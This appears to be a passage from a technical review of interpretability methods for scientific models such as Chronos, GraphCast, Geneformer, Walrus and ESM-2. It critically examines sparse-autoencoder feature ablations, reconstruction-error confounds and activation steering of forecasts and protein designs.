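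Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a feature's description. The evidence is weak if it rests on selected examples, and moderate if the description predicts activity on unseen cases, both positive and negative. It is stronger if the description also holds for hard negatives, which are cases chosen because they resemble the concept without belonging to it. By this standard, Simon and Zou's Swiss-Prot matches, the Evo 2 gene features and GraphCast's cyclone feature have moderate support. The prophage feature was tested more rigorously, using scrambled arrays and 80 outside genomes. Support for GraphCast's rain and desert features is weak because it rests on selected maps.

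| Model | Layer | Features | Source of labels | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, 8 million parameters | each of 6 | over 10,000 per layer | Swiss-Prot; Claude | single neurons; shuffled weights |
| ESM C, 6 billion parameters | 60 of 80 | 16,384 | GPT-5 | short sequence runs and BLASTp, on enzyme classes |
| Boltz-2 | 33 and 64 | 16,384 | UniProt | neurons of ESM-2 |
| Evo 2, 7 billion parameters | 26 of 32 | 32,768 | genome annotations | raw activations; a trained classifier |
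| GraphCast | 8 of 16 | 4,096 | storm maps; inspection | single neurons; random weights |
| Walrus | one layer | over 20,000 | ranking by enstrophy | numerical simulations |

### Dictionaries of untrained networks

Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a comparison in which, in several settings, dictionaries trained on randomised language models got aggregate interpretability scores similar to those of dictionaries trained on real models. A high aggregate score therefore does not show that the features reflect anything the model learned.

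The same control gave a clear result in proteins, where the dictionary from the shuffled ESM-2 matched no Swiss-Prot concepts but contained hundreds of features for individual types of amino acid. The vocabulary probably explains why proteins differ from language here. Even in a random network, the residual stream carries the vector of the current token, so a dictionary will find features for single tokens. A language model's feature for the token "bridge" is easy to describe and looks meaningful, while a protein model's feature for leucine matches nothing in a list of binding sites and domains. GraphCast is closer to the language case because its inputs, such as temperature and sunlight, are already physical concepts.

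A control using a randomised network is therefore most necessary where the inputs already have meanings that people recognise. For biological sequences, matching features to a good annotation database can partly replace this control, provided that the concepts exclude those that follow directly from sequence composition. Many of ESM C's 16,384 feature descriptions concern sites and structures that a randomised network would be unlikely to pick out, but 967 concern composition. Only a dictionary trained on a randomised ESM C could show how many of the other descriptions it would also yield.

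Lamsiyah and colleagues also mention a control that randomises parts of the SAE and leaves the model intact, which tests how much the SAE's training contributes. It would take little effort to run on ESM-2, where the scoring is automatic. Neither control shows whether the model uses a feature, because the F1 score does not involve the model's output.

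## Whether the features people can read are the ones the model uses

The fourth assumption is that the model uses the features people can read. Ablation can test this because it measures how the model's output changes when a feature is removed. If the assumption holds, removing readable features should make the model perform worse.

### What to compare an ablation with

To remove an attention head or an MLP, researchers have to replace its output with something. Zero is the simplest choice, but a head's output may never normally be near zero. Later layers then receive inputs unlike any in training, which alone can make the result worse. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that write formulas to fit data, instead of zeros uses the component's average output over 1,000 equations or its output on a specially built counterfactual equation. The average removes whatever varies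 from input to input but keeps the constant part that later layers normally receive.

For an SAE feature, zero is a more natural value, because most features are inactive on most inputs. The trouble there comes from the SAE itself. Write an activation as x = x̂ + e, where x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction and e is the reconstruction error. A common way to remove feature j is to set its value zⱼ to zero and pass the decoder's result on to the next layer, which discards e along with the feature. If M is the model's forecast error and dⱼ is the feature's direction, the measured change is

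M(x̂ − zⱼdⱼ) − M(x) = [M(x̂ − zⱼdⱼ) − M(x̂)] + [M(x̂) − M(x)].

The first bracket is the effect of the feature. The second is the error introduced by passing the activation through the SAE, which is the same for every feature. If the model doesn't use a feature, the first bracket is zero, but the feature still appears to have an effect equal to the second.

*TimeSAE* reports a dictionary for MOMENT that reconstructs its activations with an R² of 0.79, so about a fifth of the variance is lost. In language models, reconstruction errors can hurt performance as much as cutting the pretraining compute to a tenth, according to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). Researchers can't safely estimate this harm from random noise. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) found that the reconstruction changed GPT-2's next-word predictions significantly more than a random shift of the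 same length did. The gap narrowed when the random shifts followed the natural variation of the activations, by an amount that depended on the layer.

The direct remedy is to run the model on x̂ with every feature kept and use that score as the baseline. The other remedy, which Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend, is to keep the error and subtract only the feature:

x′ = x − zⱼdⱼ.

Ablating one feature at a time can miss features that the model uses, because the network may hold the same information twice. Suppose an output equals the larger of two features, a and b, and both are 1. Removing either one leaves the output at 1, so both would appear useless when tested separately, but removing both lowers the output to 0.

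### Time series: 392 harmful ablations

In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) trained dictionaries at six points in the large, 710-million-parameter version of Chronos. Each dictionary has 8,192 features, 64 of them active at a time. To label the features, Mishra generated series with known trends, level shifts, cycles and noise, and correlated each feature's activity with those properties.

Mishra then removed features one at a time at three of the 24 encoder blocks and measured the forecasts on ETT, a standard benchmark of readings from electricity transformers. The score was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a set of sampled forecasts with the real outcome. If X and X′ are two independent samples from the forecast and y is the outcome, then

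CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|.

Lower is better, and for a forecast that always gives the same value the score is simply the absolute error.

All 392 removals made the forecasts worse. The effects were largest in the middle encoder, where 26 percent of the features have labels, compared with 60 percent in the final encoder. Mishra also removed features cumulatively, starting with those that had the largest decoder weights. The last column of the table gives the scores at the start and end.

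| Encoder block | Features tested singly | Features with a label | Median rise in CRPS | Largest rise in CRPS | CRPS as removals accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (early) | 64 | 4.9% | 0.95 | 26.32 | 7.05 to 21.54 |
| 11 (middle) | 64 | 25.8% | 1.26 | 38.61 | 2.61 to 25.32 |
| 23 (final), small run | 64 | 59.8% | 2.98 | 11.65 | 3.62 to 2.73 |
| 23 (final), large run | 200 | 59.8% | 2.37 | 2.44 | 3.59 to 3.58 |

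Mishra concludes that the model uses every feature tested, and that the layers with the most readable features matter least. In the third row, each of the 64 final-encoder features seemed necessary when Mishra removed it alone, but removing all 64 together improved the score from 3.62 to 2.73. Mishra suggests that these features help with other kinds of data but hurt performance on this benchmark.

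The large run points to a simpler explanation. It used 1,024 stretches of data instead of 256, and eight sampled forecasts for each instead of four. Removing any one of 200 features raised the CRPS by 2.37 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. Two hundred features, many with quite different labels, are unlikely to be equally important to within about one percent. If their effects added up, removing all of them would have raised the CRPS by more than 470, but it was 3.59 with one feature removed and 3.58 with all 200 removed.

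The equation above predicts this if the second bracket is about 2.37 and the first is close to zero. Mishra computed each effect by subtracting the score of the untouched model, but every edited activation had passed through the SAE. The untouched score would then be about 3.59 − 2.37 = 1.22, and encoding and decoding alone would roughly triple the forecast error. Mishra does not report a score for the reconstruction with all features kept, which would show whether this explanation is correct.

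If this reading is right, the finding that every ablation was harmful is much less impressive, because reconstruction error makes any removal look harmful. The improvement from 3.62 to 2.73 is probably noise. The effects of single removals in the small run had a standard deviation of 2.07, more than twice the improvement, and the large run shows that little of that spread came from the features. If both runs ranked features the same way, the small run's 64 features were among the large run's 200, so the feature that scored 11.65 in the small run scored at most 2.44 in the large one.

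The result for the middle encoder is more reliable. A constant reconstruction error cannot explain why the score rose from 2.61 to 25.32 as more features were removed, so some of those features must matter a great deal. How many is less clear, because the median effect of 1.26 is small enough to be mostly reconstruction error, in which case half of the features tested may do almost nothing. The exact ranking of the features is also uncertain, because these results come from a small run like the very noisy one for the final encoder.

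Mishra compares readability with importance across only three layers. An edit at block 11 passes through twelve more encoder blocks, which can amplify it, so a middle layer may look critical for reasons unrelated to what its features represent. Comparing labelled with unlabelled features inside the same layer would be more informative.

A feature's activity may be no better than its label as a guide to whether the model uses it. *Superposition Is Not Necessary* (2026) reports that in PatchTST, another forecasting transformer, multiplying each of the ten most active features by five left the forecasts largely unchanged. However, those features came from inside an MLP, and the residual stream carries plenty of information past any single MLP.

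### Weather: a feature of the mesh

*Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models* (Gu and Last, 2026) reuses the dictionary that MacMillan and Ouellette trained on layer 8 of GraphCast. Gu and Last were interested in the features that follow the model's mesh, which MacMillan and Ouellette had called spurious.

To identify them, Gu and Last rotated the weather around the globe by five different angles. When the weather moves by 90 degrees of longitude, a feature that responds to storms should move with it, while a mesh feature should stay at the same mesh points. For each feature they computed

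s = corr(new pattern, old pattern left in place) − corr(new pattern, old pattern rotated),

and counted it as a mesh feature if s was at least 0.5 at all five angles. Six features passed.

They then set each of these features to zero at every step of 48-hour forecasts from six dates in 2020, a year outside GraphCast's training data. Removing one of them raised the global error in the height of the 500 hPa pressure level by 1.50 metres, or 19 percent. For comparison, removing another feature, which was active in a fixed pattern over land and covered a similar area, had almost no effect. Removing a third, which followed vorticity, the local spin of the air, had a small effect on the global error but a strong one locally.

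These comparisons make the result more convincing than the Chronos ablations. Gu and Last also paired each mesh feature with an ordinary feature of similar coverage and similar mesh connections, and reported the difference in error between the two ablated forecasts. If a and b are what the two removals subtract, then

[M(x̂ − a) − M(x)] − [M(x̂ − b) − M(x)] = M(x̂ − a) − M(x̂ − b),

so the cost of the reconstruction largely cancels out.

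The vorticity feature's apparent importance also depends heavily on the choice of score. Suppose the usual error is 8 metres everywhere, and removing a feature doubles it over one percent of the globe. The global root-mean-square error rises only to √(0.99 × 8² + 0.01 × 16²) ≈ 8.12 metres, an increase of about 1.5 percent. A feature that is crucial for forecasting a hurricane can therefore look negligible in a global average. Gu and Last did find that suppressing storm features weakened the storms in the forecast. The global score favours the mesh feature, which is active in so many places.

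Many of the other mesh features had weaker effects, especially those covering a smaller area, and the effects differed between weather variables. The experiment is therefore not evidence that mesh features generally matter more than meteorological ones. But one clear case is enough to show that GraphCast can depend on a feature with no physical meaning, and that it was a mistake to call such features spurious.

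The feature's role is less clear. Gu and Last suggest that mesh features might carry local signals to distant parts of the globe, since GraphCast moves information between regions along the mesh. In a preliminary test, they removed one mesh feature while amplifying the vorticity feature. If they were right, removing the mesh feature should have weakened the amplification's effect far from the storm, but it made almost no difference.

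The feature may also be a near-constant signal that marks certain mesh points and that later layers depend on. Setting it to zero would then harm the forecast even if the feature carried no information about the weather. Replacing its value at each mesh point with that point's average would distinguish the two possibilities. If the 19 percent rise disappeared, that would mean GraphCast depends on the feature being present but does not use it to track the atmosphere.

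### Single cells: attention and gene regulation

The scGPT and Geneformer papers present attention as a way to discover gene regulation, on the idea that if the model attends strongly from one gene to another, the first may regulate the second. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this with 37 analyses.

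Attention in Geneformer reflects biology. It agrees to some extent with a database of interacting proteins in the first layer (AUROC 0.64), and with TRRUST, a database of transcription factors and the genes they regulate, in the later layers (0.75 at layer 15).

Attention does not help predict what happens when experimenters silence a gene. Kendiukhov used data from K562, a line of leukaemia cells, in which genes had been silenced one at a time. For each of 280 silenced genes, he ranked the other genes by attention and checked whether those that had changed ranked highest. Attention from layer 13 scored 0.704, while the plain correlation between two genes' expression scored 0.703. Genes that vary a lot tend to change whatever happens to the cell, and ranking genes by their variance scored 0.881, even though this ranking needs no model and is the same for every silenced gene.

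Three simple properties of each gene (its average expression, its variance and how often it goes undetected) together scored 0.895. Adding attention lowered the score by 0.0004. In a retinal cell line, attention scored clearly higher than correlation (0.748 versus 0.658), but adding it to the three gene properties again made no practical difference.

Kendiukhov's controls suggest why. When he adjusted for the expression properties of individual genes, attention's above-chance agreement with TRRUST in K562 cells fell by about 76 percent, while correlation's fell by about 9 percent. Controlling for how similarly two genes are expressed removed only 3 percent of attention's agreement at layer 15. Attention therefore seems to be more than a copy of co-expression, but much of what it appears to capture about regulation is information about which genes are active and variable.

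Kendiukhov tested whether Geneformer relies on its "regulatory" attention heads by ranking all 324 heads by their agreement with TRRUST and setting the highest-ranked ones to zero. The experiment left out scGPT, which offers no easy way to do this. Removing the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 heads left the score between 0.701 and 0.704, with no significant drop. Removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. Kendiukhov concludes that the regulatory heads matter less than random ones and that the relevant computation is spread redundantly through the network.

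The score in this experiment, however, measures how accurate the attention is, not how well Geneformer predicts genes. The unablated score of 0.704 comes from layer 13. If the ablated scores also come from layer 13, removing anything that runs after that layer's attention could not change them. The results fit this closely. Removing all 18 heads in layer 14 did not change the score, and neither did removing the MLPs of layers 13 to 15, which run after the attention in layer 13. Removing the MLP of layer 8 lowered the score by 0.005.

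Agreement with TRRUST is strongest in the late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads probably come too late to affect the score, while most randomly chosen heads come early enough. This would also explain the erratic results of the random controls, where removing 20 heads did clear damage but removing 50 did almost none.

Geneformer's own output, by contrast, suggests that the model relies on the regulatory heads more than on most. Kendiukhov made selected heads attend equally to every gene and measured how much the model's output scores changed. They changed 23 times as much for the regulatory heads as for the same number of random heads. He presents this as a check that the interventions had really affected the model.

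The results do not prove that Geneformer can do without its regulatory heads, because removing heads can cause a large change without making the predictions worse, and late heads have a more direct route to the output. A fairer test would compare how well Geneformer still predicts hidden genes after removing its regulatory heads and after removing random heads from the same layers. So far, the results show that attention is a poor tool for predicting the effects of silencing a gene.

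Interactions between components complicate any such ranking. In a blog post about the study, *mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models*, Kendiukhov compared the effect of changing several components of scGPT at once to the sum of the effects of changing each one separately. In 10 of 16 comparisons, the two differed by more than measurement noise could explain. The median lower bound on the gap was 0.725 of the total effect, so a ranking based on separate effects could easily be wrong.

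### Single cells: labelled features

Kendiukhov's companion study, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, removed SAE features instead of heads. At layer 11 of Geneformer, it set 50 well-annotated features to zero, one at a time, to test whether the output changed more for the genes named in a feature's annotation than for other genes. The median ratio of the change for the named genes to the change for all others was 2.36, and for six features it was above 10. If the reconstruction error affected all genes equally, it would pull the ratio towards 1, so the true ratio might be higher.

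But the label and the test both depend on where the feature is active. Each feature got its label from the 20 genes on which it was most active. Setting the feature to zero changes the model's state at the positions where the feature was active, and the residual stream carries that change forward to the output at the same positions. A ratio above 1 is therefore likely even if the model does not use the biology that the label describes. A more convincing test would measure the effect on genes that belong to the same pathway but were not among the 20 that produced the label.

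The same experiment on scGPT gave a median ratio of 0.98, which would mean no specificity. But the original expression values were no longer available, so every gene had the same placeholder value of 1.0, and the result is only weak evidence about scGPT in normal use.

The study then used the silencing experiments to test whether the features follow gene regulation. Silencing changed at least one feature for 92 of 100 genes, so the features do respond to changes in the cell. But for only 3 of 48 transcription factors did the changed features match the factor's known targets. A dictionary trained on more tissues raised this to 5, but these included none of the original 3, so the increase looks more like chance than steady improvement.

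Kendiukhov attributes the failure to Geneformer, not to the dictionary. The test was demanding because TRRUST lists only a fraction of real regulatory relationships and silencing a gene changed only 2.5 features on average. Still, a feature named after a regulatory pathway evidently does not have to track what the regulator does.

Labelled features also appear to affect what single-cell models do. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, which covers scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer, reports that editing features can reduce unwanted technical effects in the output while preserving the biological signal.

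### The fourth assumption in language and science

Researchers have found similar gaps in language models between the features people can read and the ones the model uses. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) searched Google's Gemma models for features involved in translation. Of the 22 features that passed a strict discovery test, only one had robust causal effects. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), removing features changed behaviour in the expected direction, but the most selective features did not have the largest effects.

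Language models usually use features that respond to a single word in the way those features' labels suggest. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that removing such a feature significantly lowered the model's score for that word in 178 of 208 combinations of layer and dictionary. The size of the effect depended on the dictionary. In one family of SAEs, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96 to 98 percent of the time. Even in this simple case, a feature's importance partly reflects how researchers trained the SAE. None of the studies of Chronos, GraphCast or Geneformer repeated its ablations with a second kind of dictionary.

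The fourth assumption fails as a general rule in scientific models too. GraphCast's land feature has an obvious pattern, yet removing it barely changed the 500 hPa forecast. In the final encoder of Chronos, where most features have labels, removing 200 features had no visible effect beyond what reconstruction probably caused. Redundancy could explain both results, because other features may carry the same information, and the 200 removed from Chronos were only 2.4 percent of the dictionary. But a label alone is no reason to expect that the model uses a feature.

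Not everything a model uses is readable, as GraphCast's mesh feature also shows. Removing that feature raises the global error by a fifth, but anyone who searched the dictionary only for storms, humidity and sea ice would have missed it. To find such features, researchers have to rank features by their measured effect before looking for labels.

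## Steering scientific models

Ablation can show that a model depends on a feature. Steering is a harder test because researchers first decide how the output should change, then edit the activations to produce that change. It directly tests the fifth assumption, that adding a direction changes behaviour predictably. Researchers checked the steered forecasts and proteins much better in some studies than in others.

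### Difference vectors and rescaled features

One way to steer is to build a direction from examples. Researchers run a model on inputs that have some property and on inputs that lack it, average the activations in each group, and subtract:

v = (mean of h with the property) − (mean of h without it).

On a new input they replace the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength.

Many studies then shrink the result back to the original length of h, so that the edit changes only the direction. For example, if h = (3, 4), which has length 5, and v = (5, 0), then α = 1 gives (8, 4), which shrinks to about (4.5, 2.2). With α = 10, the sum is (53, 4), which shrinks to about (5.0, 0.4). The second coordinate stands for everything else the model has computed about the input. Strong steering nearly erases it, so the activation can be very abnormal even though its length is normal.

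The other way is to rescale a feature from a sparse autoencoder. As in a careful ablation, researchers can keep the reconstruction error, but they change the feature's value from zⱼ to a chosen zⱼ′ instead of to zero:

h′ = h + (zⱼ′ − zⱼ)dⱼ.

Changing a feature's value also adds a multiple of a direction, but the amount added depends on the input. Multiplying the value has no effect where the feature is inactive, while clamping it to a fixed value turns the feature on wherever the researcher applies the clamp.

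Gu and Last used a more careful rule to steer features of GraphCast:

f′ = f + (α − 1)·max(f − f_normal, 0).

Here f is the feature's value and f_normal is its typical value at the same place and time of year on days without a storm. If f = 6 and f_normal = 2, the storm accounts for an excess of 4. Setting α = 1.5 increases that excess by half and gives 8, while α = 0 removes it and gives 2. If f is below f_normal, it stays the same for any α.

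### Time series: a flat line becomes a wave

Wiliński and colleagues steered two time-series models, MOMENT and the encoder of Chronos, with difference vectors. They generated flat lines, sloping lines and sine waves, and took the median activation of each class at every layer and position. They then subtracted the flat lines' medians from the sine waves' medians to get a separate vector for each position. They stacked these vectors for all layers into a steering matrix and added λ times this matrix to the activations while the model ran.

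Given a flat series, the steered models produced a wave, a rising trend or, with a blend of the two matrices, a rising wave. Using means instead of medians made no noticeable difference. Steering a single position was not enough. A strength of about 1 worked for MOMENT and about 0.1 for Chronos. Strengths below 0.1 often had no visible effect, and strengths above 2 could produce meaningless output.

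Wiliński and colleagues judged these results mainly from plots and gave a count only for heartbeat recordings. They took 30 recordings that a classifier built on MOMENT had correctly labelled normal and steered them towards the abnormal class, and all 30 changed label. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because adding the full difference between two classes moves the average normal activation exactly onto the average abnormal one, so a classifier that reads those activations should change its answer. A cardiologist's assessment of the steered recordings would be more informative.

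The periodicity result could also arise because the steering matrix pastes a stored sine wave into the output. In the settings that Wiliński and colleagues list, every sine wave has the same amplitude, period and starting phase, and only its vertical offset varies, so a matrix with a separate vector for each position could store that one wave. An average over all positions cannot store a wave's shape, so steering with that average would better test whether the model has a general concept of periodicity.

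### Fluids: pictures and concepts

*Physics Steering* (Fear, McCabe and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of vector in Walrus, a model that simulates fluids and other continuous motion. The study took the difference between Walrus's average activations over 18 settings of shear flow with vortices and its average over 10 settings with smooth flow. Subtracting this difference from the activations for a flow with two vortices gradually smoothed the vortices away. Adding it to the activations for a smooth flow produced well-formed vortices at strengths of 0.4 to 0.5.

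Creating a vortex is a more convincing result than keeping a flow smooth. Walrus predicts the change from one step to the next, so an edit that suppressed all change would also keep a flow smooth, but it could not create a vortex. Fear and colleagues built two more vectors the same way. One blurred or sharpened the boundary between fluids, and the other made a vortex form earlier or later.

The full difference has a separate vector for each location. Adding it created large vortices, but subtracting it inverted the pressure field, whereas a flow with less rotation should have a flatter pressure field. This is what would happen if the difference contained the spatial pattern of an average vortex, because subtracting that pattern would add its negative. When Fear and colleagues averaged the difference over all locations, the inversion disappeared. The vortices were smaller and less well formed,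 even at a higher steering strength, but the other fields looked more natural.

The averaged vector also worked in systems other than the one it came from. In a simulation of compressible gas, it increased the number and size of rotating structures, especially along shock fronts, where a physicist would expect them. In a simulated chemical reaction with no fluid flow, it turned drifting spots into spirals. Fear and colleagues suggest that Walrus has an abstract representation of rotation that it uses across different kinds of physics.

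The vortex results are hard to interpret because shear flow can be unstable, so many small disturbances will grow into a vortex. Fear and colleagues found that weak steering was enough for flows already close to forming vortices, while flows further away needed steering so strong that the pressure and velocity fields became unphysical. Their figures compare positive, zero and negative steering but not random vectors of the same size, so it is unclear how much the vortices depend on this particular direction. But instability alone cannot explain why steering with the opposite sign removes vortices, or why the speed vector makes shock fronts move faster or slower.

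The choice of layer also limits the conclusion. Fear and colleagues edited the last block before the decoder, so at each time step only Walrus's decoder acted on the edit. Steering at an earlier block would better show whether the model uses the concept in its computation.

Some physical quantities may not correspond to a single direction in a model's activations. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) describes an attempt to change the direction of motion that a video model represents. Before steering, the direction of motion read by a separate probe was on average 83 degrees from the target. Steering with one to five activation directions left an error of more than 50 degrees, and reducing it to 12 degrees took about 20.

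### Cyclones: a stronger storm on demand

MacMillan and Ouellette steered the cyclone feature they had found in GraphCast. They multiplied its value by 1 + γ at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, with γ between −0.5 and 0.5. The higher γ was, the stronger the storm. At 0.5 the storm strengthened out of control, but at the other settings it kept roughly its usual path and weakened after landfall.

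They also checked whether the altered storms obeyed the laws of physics. Around the eye of a cyclone, the pressure gradient roughly balances two effects of the circling wind:

g ∂Z/∂r = v²/r + Cv,

where Z is the height of a pressure surface, r the distance from the eye, v the wind speed and C the effect of the Earth's rotation. Take a point 50 km from the eye, with C = 0.00007 per second. If the wind there rises from 50 to 60 metres per second, an increase of 20 percent, the gradient has to rise by 42 percent. An edit that strengthened both by the same percentage would fail the check. At moderate settings, the winds calculated from the pressure field closely matched those in the forecast.

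This makes the steered storms believable, but what it shows about the feature is less clear. MacMillan and Ouellette point out that the rest of the model may repair an edit. If so, the balance comes from the later layers, and the feature may carry only a rough signal of storm strength.

Gu and Last tested whether steering could make GraphCast's forecasts more accurate. GraphCast tends to underestimate how fast the central pressure falls in rapidly strengthening cyclones. Gu and Last chose seven such storms, including Ida, Haiyan and Patricia, and steered two features, one associated with convection (rising air) and the other with low-level vorticity. They steered both features at every step of a four-day forecast, within 1,500 km of the storm's starting position.

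Setting α to 0 removed a median of 2.5 hectopascals (hPa) of the predicted fall in pressure for the convection feature and 3.0 hPa for the vorticity feature. Control features that were active about as often worldwide removed less than 0.1 hPa. But inside the storms, the control features were about 2 percent as active as the convection group, so suppressing them changed very little. This control therefore shows that features must be active in the storm to affect it, but not that their meaning matters. Edits of equal size in random directions would test that better, but Gu and Last ran them only for a group of three convection features, not for the single features.

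Amplifying the convection feature reduced the error in central pressure by a median of 51 percent at the best setting for each storm. But a forecaster can't know the best setting until the storm is over. So Gu and Last also chose each storm's setting using the other six storms, as a forecaster could do with past storms. The table gives the errors in hPa.

| Storm | No steering | Convection, best setting for this storm | Convection, setting from the other six | Vorticity, setting from the other six | Bias correction |
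|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 8.87 | 2.59 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 3.96 |
| Michael | 6.40 | 1.62 | 5.72 | 2.50 | 1.78 |
| Haishen | 4.87 | 2.37 | 12.88 | 3.90 | 2.70 |
| Goni | 4.71 | 1.98 | 3.73 | 2.40 | 1.05 |
| Haiyan | 1.81 | 1.23 | 7.54 | 1.47 | 1.98 |
| Patricia | 6.56 | 6.44 | 6.50 | 3.81 | 2.28 |
| Wilma | 11.37 | 8.94 | 9.69 | 6.74 | 7.25 |
| Median | 6.40 | 2.37 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 2.28 |

When the setting was chosen using other storms, steering with the convection feature gave a median error of 7.43 hPa, worse than the 6.40 hPa without steering. Steering still helped in five of the seven storms, though the gain for Patricia was negligible, but it made Haishen and Haiyan far too deep. The best setting ranged from 1.25 for Haiyan to 3 for three of the other storms, so no single value could suit them all.

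The vorticity feature passed the same test. Its chosen setting was 3 every time, the largest Gu and Last tried, and it reduced the error in all seven storms. This is the best evidence in the study that a setting can carry over from one case to another.

Bias correction, shown in the last column, is a standard method that corrects the forecast without changing the model. For each storm, Gu and Last calculated the average amount by which GraphCast had underestimated the other six at each stage, and adjusted the forecast pressure by that amount. The median error was 2.28 hPa, slightly lower than the vorticity feature's. The comparison favours both bias correction and steering, because every storm in the set strengthened rapidly and anything that deepens storms will help where GraphCast makes them too shallow. Testing on ordinary cyclones would show whether the vorticity feature also deepens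 storms that GraphCast already predicts well.

Steering has an advantage over bias correction because it changes the whole forecast, not just one reported number. Doubling the convection or vorticity features in the forecast of Ida also strengthened the separate cyclone feature. After two days, the cyclone feature's total activity was 163 with convection doubled and 190 with vorticity doubled, compared with about 115 without steering and 213 when GraphCast received the real weather at every step.

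Gu and Last also doubled a group of three convection features in five Southern Hemisphere storms. The error fell by 70, 38, 30 and 5 percent in four of them and rose by 9 percent in the fifth. All these errors are relative to ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from a model and observations, which is also GraphCast's training data. ERA5's lowest pressures for the original seven storms are more than 40 hPa too high, so a forecast that matched ERA5 perfectly would still miss much of those storms' strength.

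Difference vectors were less successful in GraphCast. Gu and Last averaged the difference between the activations of a free-running forecast and those of a run that received the real weather, then added that average at each step. The error fell for five of seven storms when the average came from the other six. It fell for only four when they used the storm's own difference, which should have worked better. They call the test inconclusive.

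### Proteins: what a predictor can confirm

In *Steering Protein Language Models*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used difference vectors to make proteins more stable at high temperatures. They used a predictor to pick 100 stable and 100 unstable relatives of lysozyme, an enzyme found in egg white. They then added the resulting vectors at every layer after the input while the model rewrote a tenth of a protein at a time.

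Steering ESM-2 raised the average predicted stability from 56.5 to 82.2 °C, while fine-tuning the model's last layer on the stable examples reached only 63.6 °C. ESM3 gained about as much as ESM-2, and ProLLaMA, which generates sequences from left to right, gained about 11 °C. Steering also improved predicted solubility, but solubility was more sensitive to steering strength. It fell sharply at strengths above 5 and collapsed at 20, while predicted stability fell only slightly.

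Predictors produced these scores and also labelled the examples used to build the vectors. Steered sequences may therefore contain patterns the predictors associate with stability without being any more stable. In a related task, Huang and colleagues more than doubled the predicted brightness of a fluorescent protein, but the diversity of the sequences fell from 0.72 to 0.40.

Some properties can be calculated from the sequence with a formula, so they don't require a predictor. *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models* (2025) reports steering labelled neurons in two small ESM-2 models, starting from random sequences. Molecular weight, hydrophobicity (how strongly a protein repels water) and an instability index moved in the intended direction. Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering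 Protein Language Models*, used difference vectors on real proteins to target hydrophobicity, charge and the instability index. They steered low-scoring proteins toward higher values and high-scoring proteins toward lower values, and measured the gap between the two effects.

The gap between steering up and steering down matters because rewriting a protein can change a property by itself. Suppose rewriting raises hydrophobicity by 0.3 and steering adds or subtracts 0.1. Steering up then gives a rise of 0.4, and steering down gives a rise of 0.2. Taken alone, the first number would overstate the effect of steering, and the second would make steering down appear to raise hydrophobicity. Subtracting the second from the first removes the effect of rewriting, so the remaining 0.2 comes only from steering.

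By this measure, plain difference vectors barely worked except at the strongest setting. This is a poor result because hydrophobicity and charge are easy targets. They depend almost entirely on how often each amino acid occurs, so a vector can change them just by making a few amino acids more likely at every position.

Hinjos and Urcelay got much better results by correcting each edit. They trained a diffusion model on normal ESM-2 activations, added noise to each steered activation, and used the diffusion model to remove it. This pulls the activation back towards values ESM-2 normally produces. With the correction, the up and down directions separated for all three properties at most strengths, which suggests that plain steering failed partly because it pushed activations too far from normal.

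The finished proteins were still poor. Hinjos and Urcelay ran each one through ESMFold, a structure predictor that estimates its own confidence. Confidence was similarly mediocre whatever the starting protein, with or without the correction. The main cause was the amount of rewriting. Each of the thirty rounds rewrote a tenth of the positions, so each position was rewritten three times on average. The correction did not last either. When they fed the finished sequences back into ESM-2, the corrected ones produced activations no closer to normal than the uncorrected ones.

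In the same study, Hinjos and Urcelay chose the sparse feature that best detected each of four structures and clamped it while the model rewrote a random sequence. Only helices became reliably more common. The feature for zinc fingers, small folds that hold a zinc atom, was an excellent detector, with an F1 of 0.907, but clamping it never produced a zinc finger. An apparent increase in coiled coils turned out to be ordinary helices. Hinjos and Urcelay point out that a helix depends on nearby amino acids, while the other structures need distant parts of the chain to fit together. Clamping makes the same change at each position, which can encourage a helix but does not coordinate distant parts of the chain.

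Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026) directly compared the two ways of steering in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*. They used the smallest ESM-2 and seven sets of laboratory measurements, each covering many mutants of one protein. From these measurements they identified circuits of sparse features that predict how well a mutant works, and clamped features in those circuits to high values. They also built difference vectors from the activations of good and bad mutants. Each design could differ from the natural protein by at most five mutations.

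Clamping circuit features gave a higher average score than the difference vector for all seven proteins. For a green fluorescent protein, for example, the averages were 4.17 for circuits, 2.93 for the difference vector and 2.74 for random mutations. For two of the seven proteins, the difference vector did worse on average than random mutations.

Tsui and colleagues give two explanations. There may be too few good mutants to estimate a reliable direction, since some datasets contain only about 1,000. The mutants also differ from the natural protein by only one or two amino acids, so the vector may work only for close variants of that protein. The second explanation seems more likely, because Huang and colleagues got most of their gains in ESM-2 with only about 100 examples of each kind, using different natural proteins rather than near-copies of one.

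The comparison may also favour circuits. A convolutional network trained on the measurements scored every design, and Tsui and colleagues had used networks with the same architecture to find the circuits. Clamping therefore pushes towards designs that such a network scores highly, while nothing comparable guides a difference vector. The result shows that circuit features raise a trained network's score more than difference vectors do, but it is unknown whether the designs work better in a test tube.

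Other protein studies have the same limitation. *Sparse Autoencoders in Protein Engineering Campaigns* selects features that correlate with measured activity in variants of amylase, a starch-digesting enzyme. Clamping or removing those features increased the predicted activity of new sequences. A review, *Steering generative models for protein design*, describes this work as steering towards more active enzymes, without saying that the activity was predicted.

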